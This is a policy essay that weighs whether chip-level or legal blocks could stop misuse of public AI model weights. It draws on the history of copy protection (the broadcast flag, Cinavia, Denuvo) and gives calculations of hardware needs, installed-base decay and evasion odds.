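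The bill S. 2048 defined a device as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, makes them visible or audible, or retrieves them and passes them on. That includes almost every computer. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a slide summarising the bill, says it would probably make open-source players and general-purpose computers illegal. A rule for any device that can run an AI model would be about as broad.

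Manufacturers, consumer groups and copyright owners would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, would have written one. If they succeeded and every later step took the full time allowed, the ban on sales would have begun about two years and seven months after the bill became law. Consumers could still have used or resold devices they bought before it began.

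The bill also required any software in the standard to be based on open-source code, which a device's owner can easily edit. The bill therefore relied on the law to keep the detector in place. Anyone who knowingly removed it would have faced US copyright law's penalties for breaking copy protection.

Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, opposed the bill and said it would not pass that year, according to the trade publication TWICE. Congress never passed it.

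### The broadcast flag

In November 2003 the FCC adopted a narrower rule for digital television, which stations broadcast unencrypted. A station could add a "broadcast flag" to its signal, a short code indicating that receivers should not redistribute the programme, for example over the internet. Receivers only had to read the flag, not recognise the programme. Public weights carry no such flag, and a user could delete one if it were added.

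The FCC's broadcast flag rule applied to equipment with a digital television tuner made on or after 1 July 2005, including computers with tuners. Stations could choose whether to use the flag. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* explains that older digital sets would have kept working without restriction. Manufacturers of new sets had to make the protection hard to defeat for "an ordinary user using generally available tools or equipment". An expert could still have extracted a programme and shared it with everyone else.

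The FCC admitted that mass copying of high-quality broadcasts was not imminent. At the time, an hour of high-definition television could take 10 to 15 hours to download. The FCC still wanted to act early, which makes some sense for a rule about devices, since every year of delay puts more unrestricted devices into people's homes.

Library and consumer organisations challenged the rule, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before manufacturers had to comply. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power to regulate televisions only while they were receiving a broadcast, and the flag had no effect until the broadcast was over.

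To bring the case, the organisations had to show that the rule would harm at least one of their members. Librarians at North Carolina State University were helping a professor put short, password-protected clips from a Univision show online for a Spanish course. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, and the flag would probably have blocked it.

The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether the broadcast flag conflicted with copyright law. Two bills in 2006 would have supplied the missing authority, but neither became law. By then, as the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee noted at a hearing, manufacturers had begun building compliant devices. The rule failed for lack of legal authority, so nobody learned how well it would have worked. A US agency that wanted to control what a chip computes after its sale would likewise need a law that clearly gives it that power.

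### Cinavia in Blu-ray players

Film companies eventually used contracts to get watermark detectors into players. Cinavia is an inaudible watermark in the soundtracks of many cinema releases and some Blu-ray films. A player with the detector stops playback if it finds the cinema mark, because home viewers should not have that version. If it finds the Blu-ray mark in a copy without the disc's encryption, it mutes the sound.

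In 2012 the technology site AnandTech tested this on a PlayStation 3. The console stopped playing a noisy camcorder recording of *The Wolfman* within seconds. It also muted re-encoded copies of two Blu-ray films, one within a minute and the other after more than 20 minutes. So the mark survived a fair amount of ordinary alteration, which Biddle and colleagues had doubted any watermark could do. But from 2013, some programs removed it by cutting the marked passages out of the soundtrack.

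Manufacturers accepted the detector because AACS LA required it in the Blu-ray licence, and a player without that licence could not open encrypted discs. AACS LA could therefore use its control over encrypted films to police unencrypted copies as well. The developer of a public model has no such leverage over chip makers, because their chips can run the weights without anything from the developer. A government would need another source of leverage, such as access to its market or permission to export.

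The licence covered only players that manufacturers submitted for certification after 1 February 2012, so shops could keep selling older models. Industry insiders told AnandTech that the certification tests would not check for the detector for at least another 8 to 12 months. But manufacturers could add the detector to players they had already sold. Philips (2017) offered an update that enabled Cinavia on its older players, and an update also added it to the PlayStation 3.

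Only products covered by the Blu-ray licence had to contain the detector. As AnandTech's *Cinavia DRM* pointed out, anyone with a pirated film could play it on a computer or a $40 media player. The restriction mainly affected owners of Blu-ray players, including those who had backed up discs they had bought.

If new data-centre chips contained a detector for forbidden models, people might run those models on ordinary computers and gaming cards instead, making these the equivalent of the $40 player. Whether that would work depends on how much hardware a model needs.

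### Memory and speed

People often say that public weights run on any hardware. For practical use, the machine needs enough memory to hold the weights, and it has to read them quickly. The memory is easy to calculate:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

At 4 bits, or half a byte, a model with 8 billion weights needs 4 gigabytes.

For each token a language model produces, the processor must read every weight it uses from memory, and for a single user this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, therefore sets a limit on speed:

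maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token, so the 8-billion-weight model has to read 4 gigabytes from memory each time. With a bandwidth of 80 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 80 ÷ 4 = 20 tokens a second. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word answer would take at least 33 seconds or so.

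Many larger models are divided into groups of weights called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The machine must store all the weights but reads only the active ones. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, needs about 525 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight and reads 24.5 gigabytes per token. With the same bandwidth, it can generate at most about 3.3 tokens a second, so a 500-word answer would take nearly three and a half minutes.

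These examples are close to real models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes of memory but uses only about 5.1 billion weights per token. At 80 gigabytes a second, it can therefore generate at most about 31 tokens a second, which is faster than the much smaller dense model. A desktop computer with 96 gigabytes of ordinary memory could hold it without an AI chip.

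The next table applies the formula to machines on sale before 2026, which are already part of the installed base. The limits are in tokens per second at 4 bits per weight, unless the table gives another figure.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Dense model, 8 billion weights | 1.05 trillion weights, 49 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory | Often 16–64 GB | 90 GB/s | 22 | Does not fit |
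| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 448 | Does not fit |
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | Up to 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 205 | Just too big; about 44 at 3 bits per weight |
| Server with 12 channels of DDR5-4800 memory | 768 GB or more | 461 GB/s | 115 | 19 |
| Four Nvidia H200 data-centre chips | 564 GB | 4,800 GB/s each | 1,200 on one chip | About 780 |

Actual speeds are lower, sometimes much lower, because no program uses the full bandwidth and because chips that share a model must also exchange data. Running the model also takes extra memory for the conversation, and the program must support the model's design.

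Long inputs add another delay. The machine can process many input tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. With 49 billion active weights, each token takes about 98 billion operations. A processor performing a trillion operations a second would need about 16 minutes to process a 10,000-token document before it began to answer.

A machine with too little memory to hold the weights can sometimes read them from its drive instead. A fast consumer drive delivers about 7 gigabytes a second, so the trillion-weight model would need at least 3.5 seconds per token, or 39 minutes for a 500-word answer. That is too slow to be useful to a business and very slow for a hobbyist, but someone who badly wanted the answer could wait.

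The claim that weights run on any hardware is therefore roughly true of small models. For the largest models, it is true only for people who have expensive machines or can accept very slow output. But the server in the table uses an ordinary processor, so a rule that covers only AI chips would not apply to it.

### How quickly old devices disappear

Any rule for new devices leaves the installed base as it is, at least at first. If owners replace a fraction r of their devices each year, the share of old devices still in use after t years is:

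share remaining = (1 − r)ᵗ

If owners replace a fifth of the remaining old devices each year, about 33% (0.8⁵) will be left after five years and 11% after ten. If they replace a tenth each year, 59% will be left after five years, and if they replace a third, 13%. These figures hold only if a device's age doesn't affect its chance of being replaced. If every device lasted exactly five years, none would be left after five years.

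The replacement rate can also mislead, because a company that replaces a chip may sell the old one. The old chip then leaves the company's records but stays in the installed base.

For AI, the share of computing power matters as well as the share of devices. If total AI computing power grows by a factor g each year, today's stock makes up 1/gᵗ of the total after t years, even if nobody scraps any of it:

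| Growth in total computing power per year | Today's stock as a share of the total after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 30% | 13% |
| 2-fold | 12.5% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 1% |
| 4-fold | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The 2.5-fold row is an illustration, like the replacement rate of a fifth. The growth of the largest training runs is better documented. O'Gara and colleagues put it at more than fourfold a year over the last decade, and Ansari cites a doubling roughly every six months, which is about the same rate. But these figures measure how much computation a developer uses to train one model, which can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the chips.

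Growth also has a drawback for supporters of chip controls, because every new chip adds to the unrestricted stock until compliant chips go on sale. Ansari estimated that developing the hardware would take 18 months to four years. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 4 times today's size after 18 months and 39 times after four years, so waiting for a better design would leave far more computing power outside the rule.

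### A small share and a large stock

The shrinking share matters most for industrial use. A company serving a forbidden model to ten million people, each requesting 1,000 tokens a day, would need to produce about 116,000 tokens a second. If each server produced one answer at a time, the company would need more than 6,000 of the servers in the table, all running at their theoretical limit. A real service would need fewer, because a server can read the weights once and use them for many customers' answers. The company would still have to assemble a large amount of old hardware, while its rivals bought new chips.

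Old chips also become more expensive to use relative to new ones. Gomes cites Stanford University figures that AI hardware costs fall by about 30% a year and energy efficiency improves by 40%. If those trends continue for three years, new hardware will do the same work for about a third of the purchase cost, and a three-year-old chip will use about 2.7 times as much electricity per answer as a new one. A company that depended on unrestricted chips would find it increasingly hard to compete.

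One determined user faces none of this pressure. Suppose owners have a million unrestricted data-centre chips when the rule takes effect, and retire a fifth of the remaining chips each year. About 512,000 would be left after three years and 328,000 after five. These may be a negligible share of the world's computing power, but the user needs only one to run gpt-oss-120b, or four for the trillion-weight model. Even at 3.3 tokens a second, a machine running for 24 hours would produce about 280,000 tokens, the length of two novels.

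The old stock may also become more useful to such a person over time. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Part of the drop came from better hardware, but smaller models also came to match earlier, larger ones. If that continues, a chip that cannot run today's most capable public model may be able to run one just as capable in a few years.

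Updates could bring some old devices under the rule, as they did with Cinavia. PlayStation owners had a reason to install them, since Sony requires current software for online play. A person who runs a model offline can keep the old driver and inference program indefinitely. An update could reach most companies, because they need security fixes and technical support, but it would do little about someone trying to avoid it.

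### Gaming cards and ordinary processors

A rule could include consumer hardware from the start, but few proposals do. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt it to focus on frontier developers, who are few and whose models raise the maximum capability available to attackers.

Gomes names two free programs, Ollama and LM Studio, that let people run quantised models on consumer computers without monitoring by a cloud provider. The Qwen3.5 family of public models, released in February 2026, came with quantised versions for local use and official instructions for running the models, so users no longer have to quantise them themselves.

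The exemption could also help larger users. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought many gaming cards and connected them to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Some did it because the cards were cheaper, and others did it to avoid export-controlled products. Connecting cards is awkward for a model that doesn't fit on one card, but a service that runs a small model can put a separate copy on each.

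Lowering the threshold to cover such hardware would affect many harmless users. Ansari cites a warning that rules strict enough to block attacks from miniature AI systems would significantly disrupt academic and business work. He also quotes the sceptic Milton Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require total control of the infrastructure. Mueller's claim is too strong for industrial services, which depend on large purchases and a lot of electricity, but it seems about right for an 8-billion-weight model on a laptop.

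### A few factories and several governments

Advanced chips are easier to regulate than most products because few companies can make them. O'Gara and colleagues name TSMC in manufacturing, Nvidia in design and ASML in manufacturing equipment. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. A rule for advanced AI chips could start with a handful of companies, whereas the Hollings bill would have had to reach every company that made a media player or wrote the software for one.

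The same factories make many of the processors in laptops and gaming cards, so a government could in principle extend the rule to those processors without finding many more manufacturers. The difficulty would be the number of buyers, all of whom would receive restricted machines because a few might misuse theirs.

Large AI systems are also concentrated in two countries, which makes control easier. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover around 90% of that performance. A rule in only one country would leave the other's chip makers free to sell unrestricted hardware, much as companies outside the Blu-ray licence sold media players without Cinavia.

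Assessments differ on how soon that would matter. Ansari reports one that puts Chinese chip making "generations behind" in important areas, and another that finds China's recent chips approaching the performance of Western designs. A third puts self-sufficiency years, if not decades, away. He also describes a game-theory model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own development, while lenient ones let buyers get around them. Ansari concludes that developing chip controls may take about as long as a few manufacturers continue to dominate.

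Chip smuggling is already a problem. By December 2025, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, according to Gomes. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,300 chips. A company building a frontier model would need many more, but these would be enough for over a thousand people to run the trillion-weight model on four chips each.

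The concentration of chipmaking also gives less control over inference than over training. When a model serves one user, its speed depends mainly on memory, so an older chip design with enough memory can run the model adequately. A country that could not make a competitive training chip might still make an adequate one for running public weights.

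## How much evasion can a block tolerate?

A rule for new chips would leave many unrestricted machines in use, and some owners would tamper with the restricted ones. Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the block. If 1% of a game's paying customers switch to pirated copies, the seller loses about 1% of its revenue. But if a government is trying to prevent a catastrophic attack, one person who evades the block may be enough to carry it out.

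### One evader among 300

Suppose a public model could help kill thousands of people, and 300 groups have the skill and the wish to use it that way. A block gives each group only a 1% chance of getting past it. The chance that at least one group succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

On average the block stops 297 of the 300 groups, but it still probably fails. To reduce the chance of any evasion to 5%, it would have to limit each group's chance of evading it to about 0.017%, or 1 in 5,850.

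The calculation assumes that every group has the same chance of evading the block and that one group's success doesn't affect another's. In practice, a group that finds a way to unlock a chip may publish it. In the extreme case, where all 300 groups succeed or fail together, there is a 1% chance that all of them evade the block and a 99% chance that none do. The chance of at least one evader is then only 1%, but the average number of evaders is still three.

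A block's value also depends on how hard the attack is once a group has the model running, since the group may still need materials, equipment and luck. Suppose each of the 300 groups has a 1% chance of carrying out its attack once it has the model. Without a block, the chance of at least one attack is 95%. If each group has a 1% chance of evading the block, its chance of evading it and then succeeding is 1 in 10,000, so the overall risk falls to about 3%. A block this leaky is nearly useless if evading it is the only hard step, but very valuable if the attack is also hard. The 3% is probably too low, though, because the groups best able to evade a block are likely to be the ones best able to carry out an attack.

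The harm from common misuse, such as fraud, depends more on how many people take part. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. If 100,000 people misuse a model and a block deters 80% of them, the harm falls by roughly 80%, even though 20,000 people still get through.

A block can tolerate some evasion only if the people who evade it don't supply everyone else. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma give the example of WormGPT, which criminals use to write malware and phishing emails. It is built on the public model GPT-J, and its customers don't have to run a model themselves. But anyone selling such a service has to find customers and take payment, which leaves the police more evidence than a model file on a private disk does.

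### What Denuvo is worth to a game publisher

Publishers use Denuvo, a commercial protection system, to stop people from playing pirated copies of PC games. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue it protects. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

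Sales figures for most games are not public, so Volckmann had to estimate how far sales dropped after somebody released a crack, which lets people play the game without paying. He based his estimate on the number of new user reviews on Steam, combined for single-player games with the average number of active players.

Most games sell less over time anyway, so he also had to separate the effect of the crack from the normal decline. TechSpot reports that he relied on crack dates because they seemed random: price, popularity and genre did not predict how soon a game would be cracked. If the dates are random, games cracked early are otherwise similar to games cracked late, and a difference in their sales is probably due to piracy.

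WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives his estimates by the date of the crack. The last column applies them to a game that would have earned $10 million with its protection intact.

| When the crack appears | Loss of total revenue | Loss on a $10 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $2 million |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $500,000 |
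| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Later cracks cost publishers less because fewer sales remain. Over the first twelve weeks, revenue for cracked games was lower by a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, according to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, since many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems.

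The study is decent evidence that imperfect DRM can pay, though reviews and player counts are only a rough guide to revenue. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study can't directly measure how many customers avoid a game because of it. Publishers also have to subtract Denuvo's fees from the revenue it protects, as Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* points out.

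Biddle and colleagues argued that a seller competing with pirates would probably make more money from unprotected files, because a customer who can get an unrestricted copy for free has little reason to pay for a restricted one. Their argument assumes that a pirated copy already exists. Denuvo usually remains uncracked through a game's first twelve weeks, so the publisher often has no pirated copy to compete with during the period that matters most to it.

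### Delay after publication

A public model has no such protected period, because anyone can download a working copy on the day of release. A block introduced later delays only people who have not yet downloaded the model or who have no unrestricted machine to run it on. The danger also isn't concentrated in the first twelve weeks, because a group could download a model now and use it in three years.

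Delay can still reduce the risk. Suppose an unrestricted model creates a 2% chance of disaster each year. Preventing all misuse for six months avoids about one percentage point of risk. If nothing else changes, the risk then returns to 2% a year. But if defenders use the six months to halve that annual risk, they avoid about another percentage point in every later year.

Whether defenders can prepare during a delay depends on the threat. A software company can often fix a security hole within weeks, although some customers will install the update late and some old equipment will never get it. Building new vaccine factories takes far longer. A few months of delay would therefore probably help more against hacking than against biological weapons.

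Defenders can also prepare before a model is public. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, while Nobel and colleagues cite a more recent average of about three months. When a closed model shows a dangerous skill, defenders may therefore have three months to a year before a public model has it too.

A developer can gain time by releasing a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe giving people partial access first, watching for unexpected uses, and changing the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. The developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge. Removing this material has worked in some experiments on biological risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. It may also be poorly suited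 to preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Where weak protection works

Biddle and colleagues thought weak protection could be enough under some conditions, including when groups of users are isolated or downloads are slow. Those two conditions mostly don't apply to a popular public model. An obscure fine-tuned version with a few dozen users would be easier to suppress, because few people could pass it on.

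Even the trillion-weight model from the earlier calculations takes less than 12 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection, which is only a minor inconvenience. In 2002, being able to rent a film for a few dollars also discouraged downloading. Most people today can likewise use a capable model online without buying a server, but that doesn't deter someone who wants help that the online services refuse to give.

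Biddle and colleagues also thought sellers to companies had less to fear, because companies mostly try to stay legal and will police their own networks. They noted that individual employees often ran file-sharing servers without their managers' knowledge, but that companies could remove these fairly easily.

The same would probably be true of a banned model. A company that offers AI services could lose its customers, cloud suppliers and bank accounts if it openly broke the law. A ban could therefore end most commercial use of the model within a country, even if no chip could recognise it. Many people who had relied on those services would not own a machine that could run the model. But companies in other countries could continue to use it, and so could criminal groups, which have no reputation to protect.

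### What anti-circumvention law covers

US copyright law supports DRM mainly through 17 U.S.C. 1201, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and selling or giving away tools designed mainly for that purpose.

A measure qualifies as an access control if it normally requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. The encryption on a Blu-ray disc fits this definition well because a player has to apply a key, and the film's owner has authorised licensed players to do so.

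The comparison with encrypted content doesn't fit weights published unencrypted under a permissive licence, because there is no protection to circumvent. Anyone can read gpt-oss-120b without a key, and OpenAI has already given permission to use and change it.

Copyright may not protect weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* explains that EU law does not treat expression as original if its technical function dictates it. Each weight is a number that works as an instruction, and there is no other way to express it. American scholars have similar doubts.

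Section 1201 does not clearly cover a lock on the chip either. Someone who disables a chip operating licence gains the use of a processor, not access to the weights, which they could already read. Permission to use the processor also comes from the chip licence's issuer, not from the model's copyright owner.

A chip maker might reply that the lock protects the chip's built-in software, which is copyrighted. That argument could work against an attacker who had to decrypt the software, but it would be weaker against one who bypassed the lock electrically and never touched the software. Section 1201 also has exceptions for encryption research, for making programs work together, and for good-faith security testing with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. A government that wanted to punish people for unlocking chips would do better to pass a law specifically about that.

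Section 1201 generally does not require manufacturers to build detectors or otherwise design their products to respond to any particular protection measure. It makes an exception for analogue video recorders. Starting 18 months after the law's enactment, manufacturers could sell new VHS recorders only if the recorders conformed to a named copy-control technology. Congress was therefore willing to require one kind of device to respond to one known signal, a far smaller demand than the Hollings bill made.

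Banning tools makes them harder to sell openly, but it may not stop them from spreading. Nobel and colleagues cite a court decision that barred a developer from publishing a program to decrypt DVDs. Biddle and colleagues report that the code for breaking DVD protection still spread across websites and appeared on T-shirts.

### Removals by hosting sites

Copyright owners had more success against websites that openly hosted music. In the late 1990s, universities, companies and internet providers ran many of the servers that held MP3 files. According to Biddle and colleagues, legal threats soon drove these sites out of the mainstream. A court later made Napster block searches for certain names and then police its whole network for copyrighted music. Napster lost users as its selection shrank.

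Model-hosting sites are similarly exposed. They have staff, investors and a lawful business to protect, and most people who want a model look for it there. But removing a file does not delete existing copies. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but people who already had it kept sharing it elsewhere. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users hosted copies on the same site.

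Hosting sites don't always agree to remove a model. Nobel and colleagues cite one person's account of this, a December 2024 post in which David Evan Harris reported that Hugging Face refused to take down projects known to be built on datasets containing large amounts of child sexual abuse material.

Nobel and colleagues consider making hosts liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Liability would give hosts a reason to act before a court ordered them to. It could also lead cautious hosts to remove harmless models or drop small developers who can't afford lawyers.

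### Proposed limits on models

Legislators have proposed several broader restrictions:

- Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would ban imports of AI from China, which could include downloading a model such as DeepSeek's R1.
- California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to meet safety duties after release. Nobel and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable open models could not have complied, since they cannot monitor or repair other people's copies.
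- The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of possessing or distributing AI models designed to create child sexual abuse material.

The American chip bills close to passing in December 2026 concern sales and tracking, and would not stop anyone from downloading a model.

A US export rule of January 2025 restricted the transfer of advanced closed weights but exempted open ones, and the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal that May. Nobel and colleagues explain that extending such controls to public weights would be drastic because it would in effect prohibit even Americans from publishing weights openly. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and anyone in the world can download from sites such as Hugging Face.

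Critics consider Hawley's approach impractical because stopping downloads of weights already online would require invasive surveillance. The approach could also conflict with the First Amendment. In the 1990s, federal courts held that source code could count as protected speech. Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that this protection does not extend to weights, because people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights serve only as instructions for machines. Other scholars disagree, and the question remains open.

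The British offence is narrower because it covers models designed for one illegal purpose. Police who find such a model on a seized computer can prosecute its owner without stopping the computer from running it. This approach doesn't help much with a general-purpose model that millions of people use lawfully and a few use to plan an attack.

### Who the friction stops

Supporters of a partial block can point out that most people dislike inconvenience. Denuvo protected revenue because many players bought a game when a free copy wasn't immediately available. If the large hosting sites removed a dangerous model and companies stopped offering it, casual users would probably choose another. Nobel and colleagues add that restrictions on advanced chips can make nominally open weights unusable for people who lack the hardware. An extra obstacle could also stop would-be attackers who are impulsive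 or have little technical skill.

Opponents reply that the block mostly affects law-abiding users. A hospital would give up a banned model immediately, while a determined attacker would keep a copy and look for an old server to run it on. Nobel and colleagues cite a study in which Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, diagnosed complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital about as well as leading proprietary models, and a hospital can run it on its own machines. Casper and colleagues note that releasing R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model, work that a ban could also stop.

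For common misuse, the supporters have the better argument, provided that a few skilled evaders don't serve everyone else. For a catastrophic attack, the answer depends heavily on how many groups could carry one out. If 10 groups each have an independent 1% chance of evading the block, the chance that at least one evades it is about 10%, compared with 95% for 300 groups. The block would burden lawful users equally in both cases.
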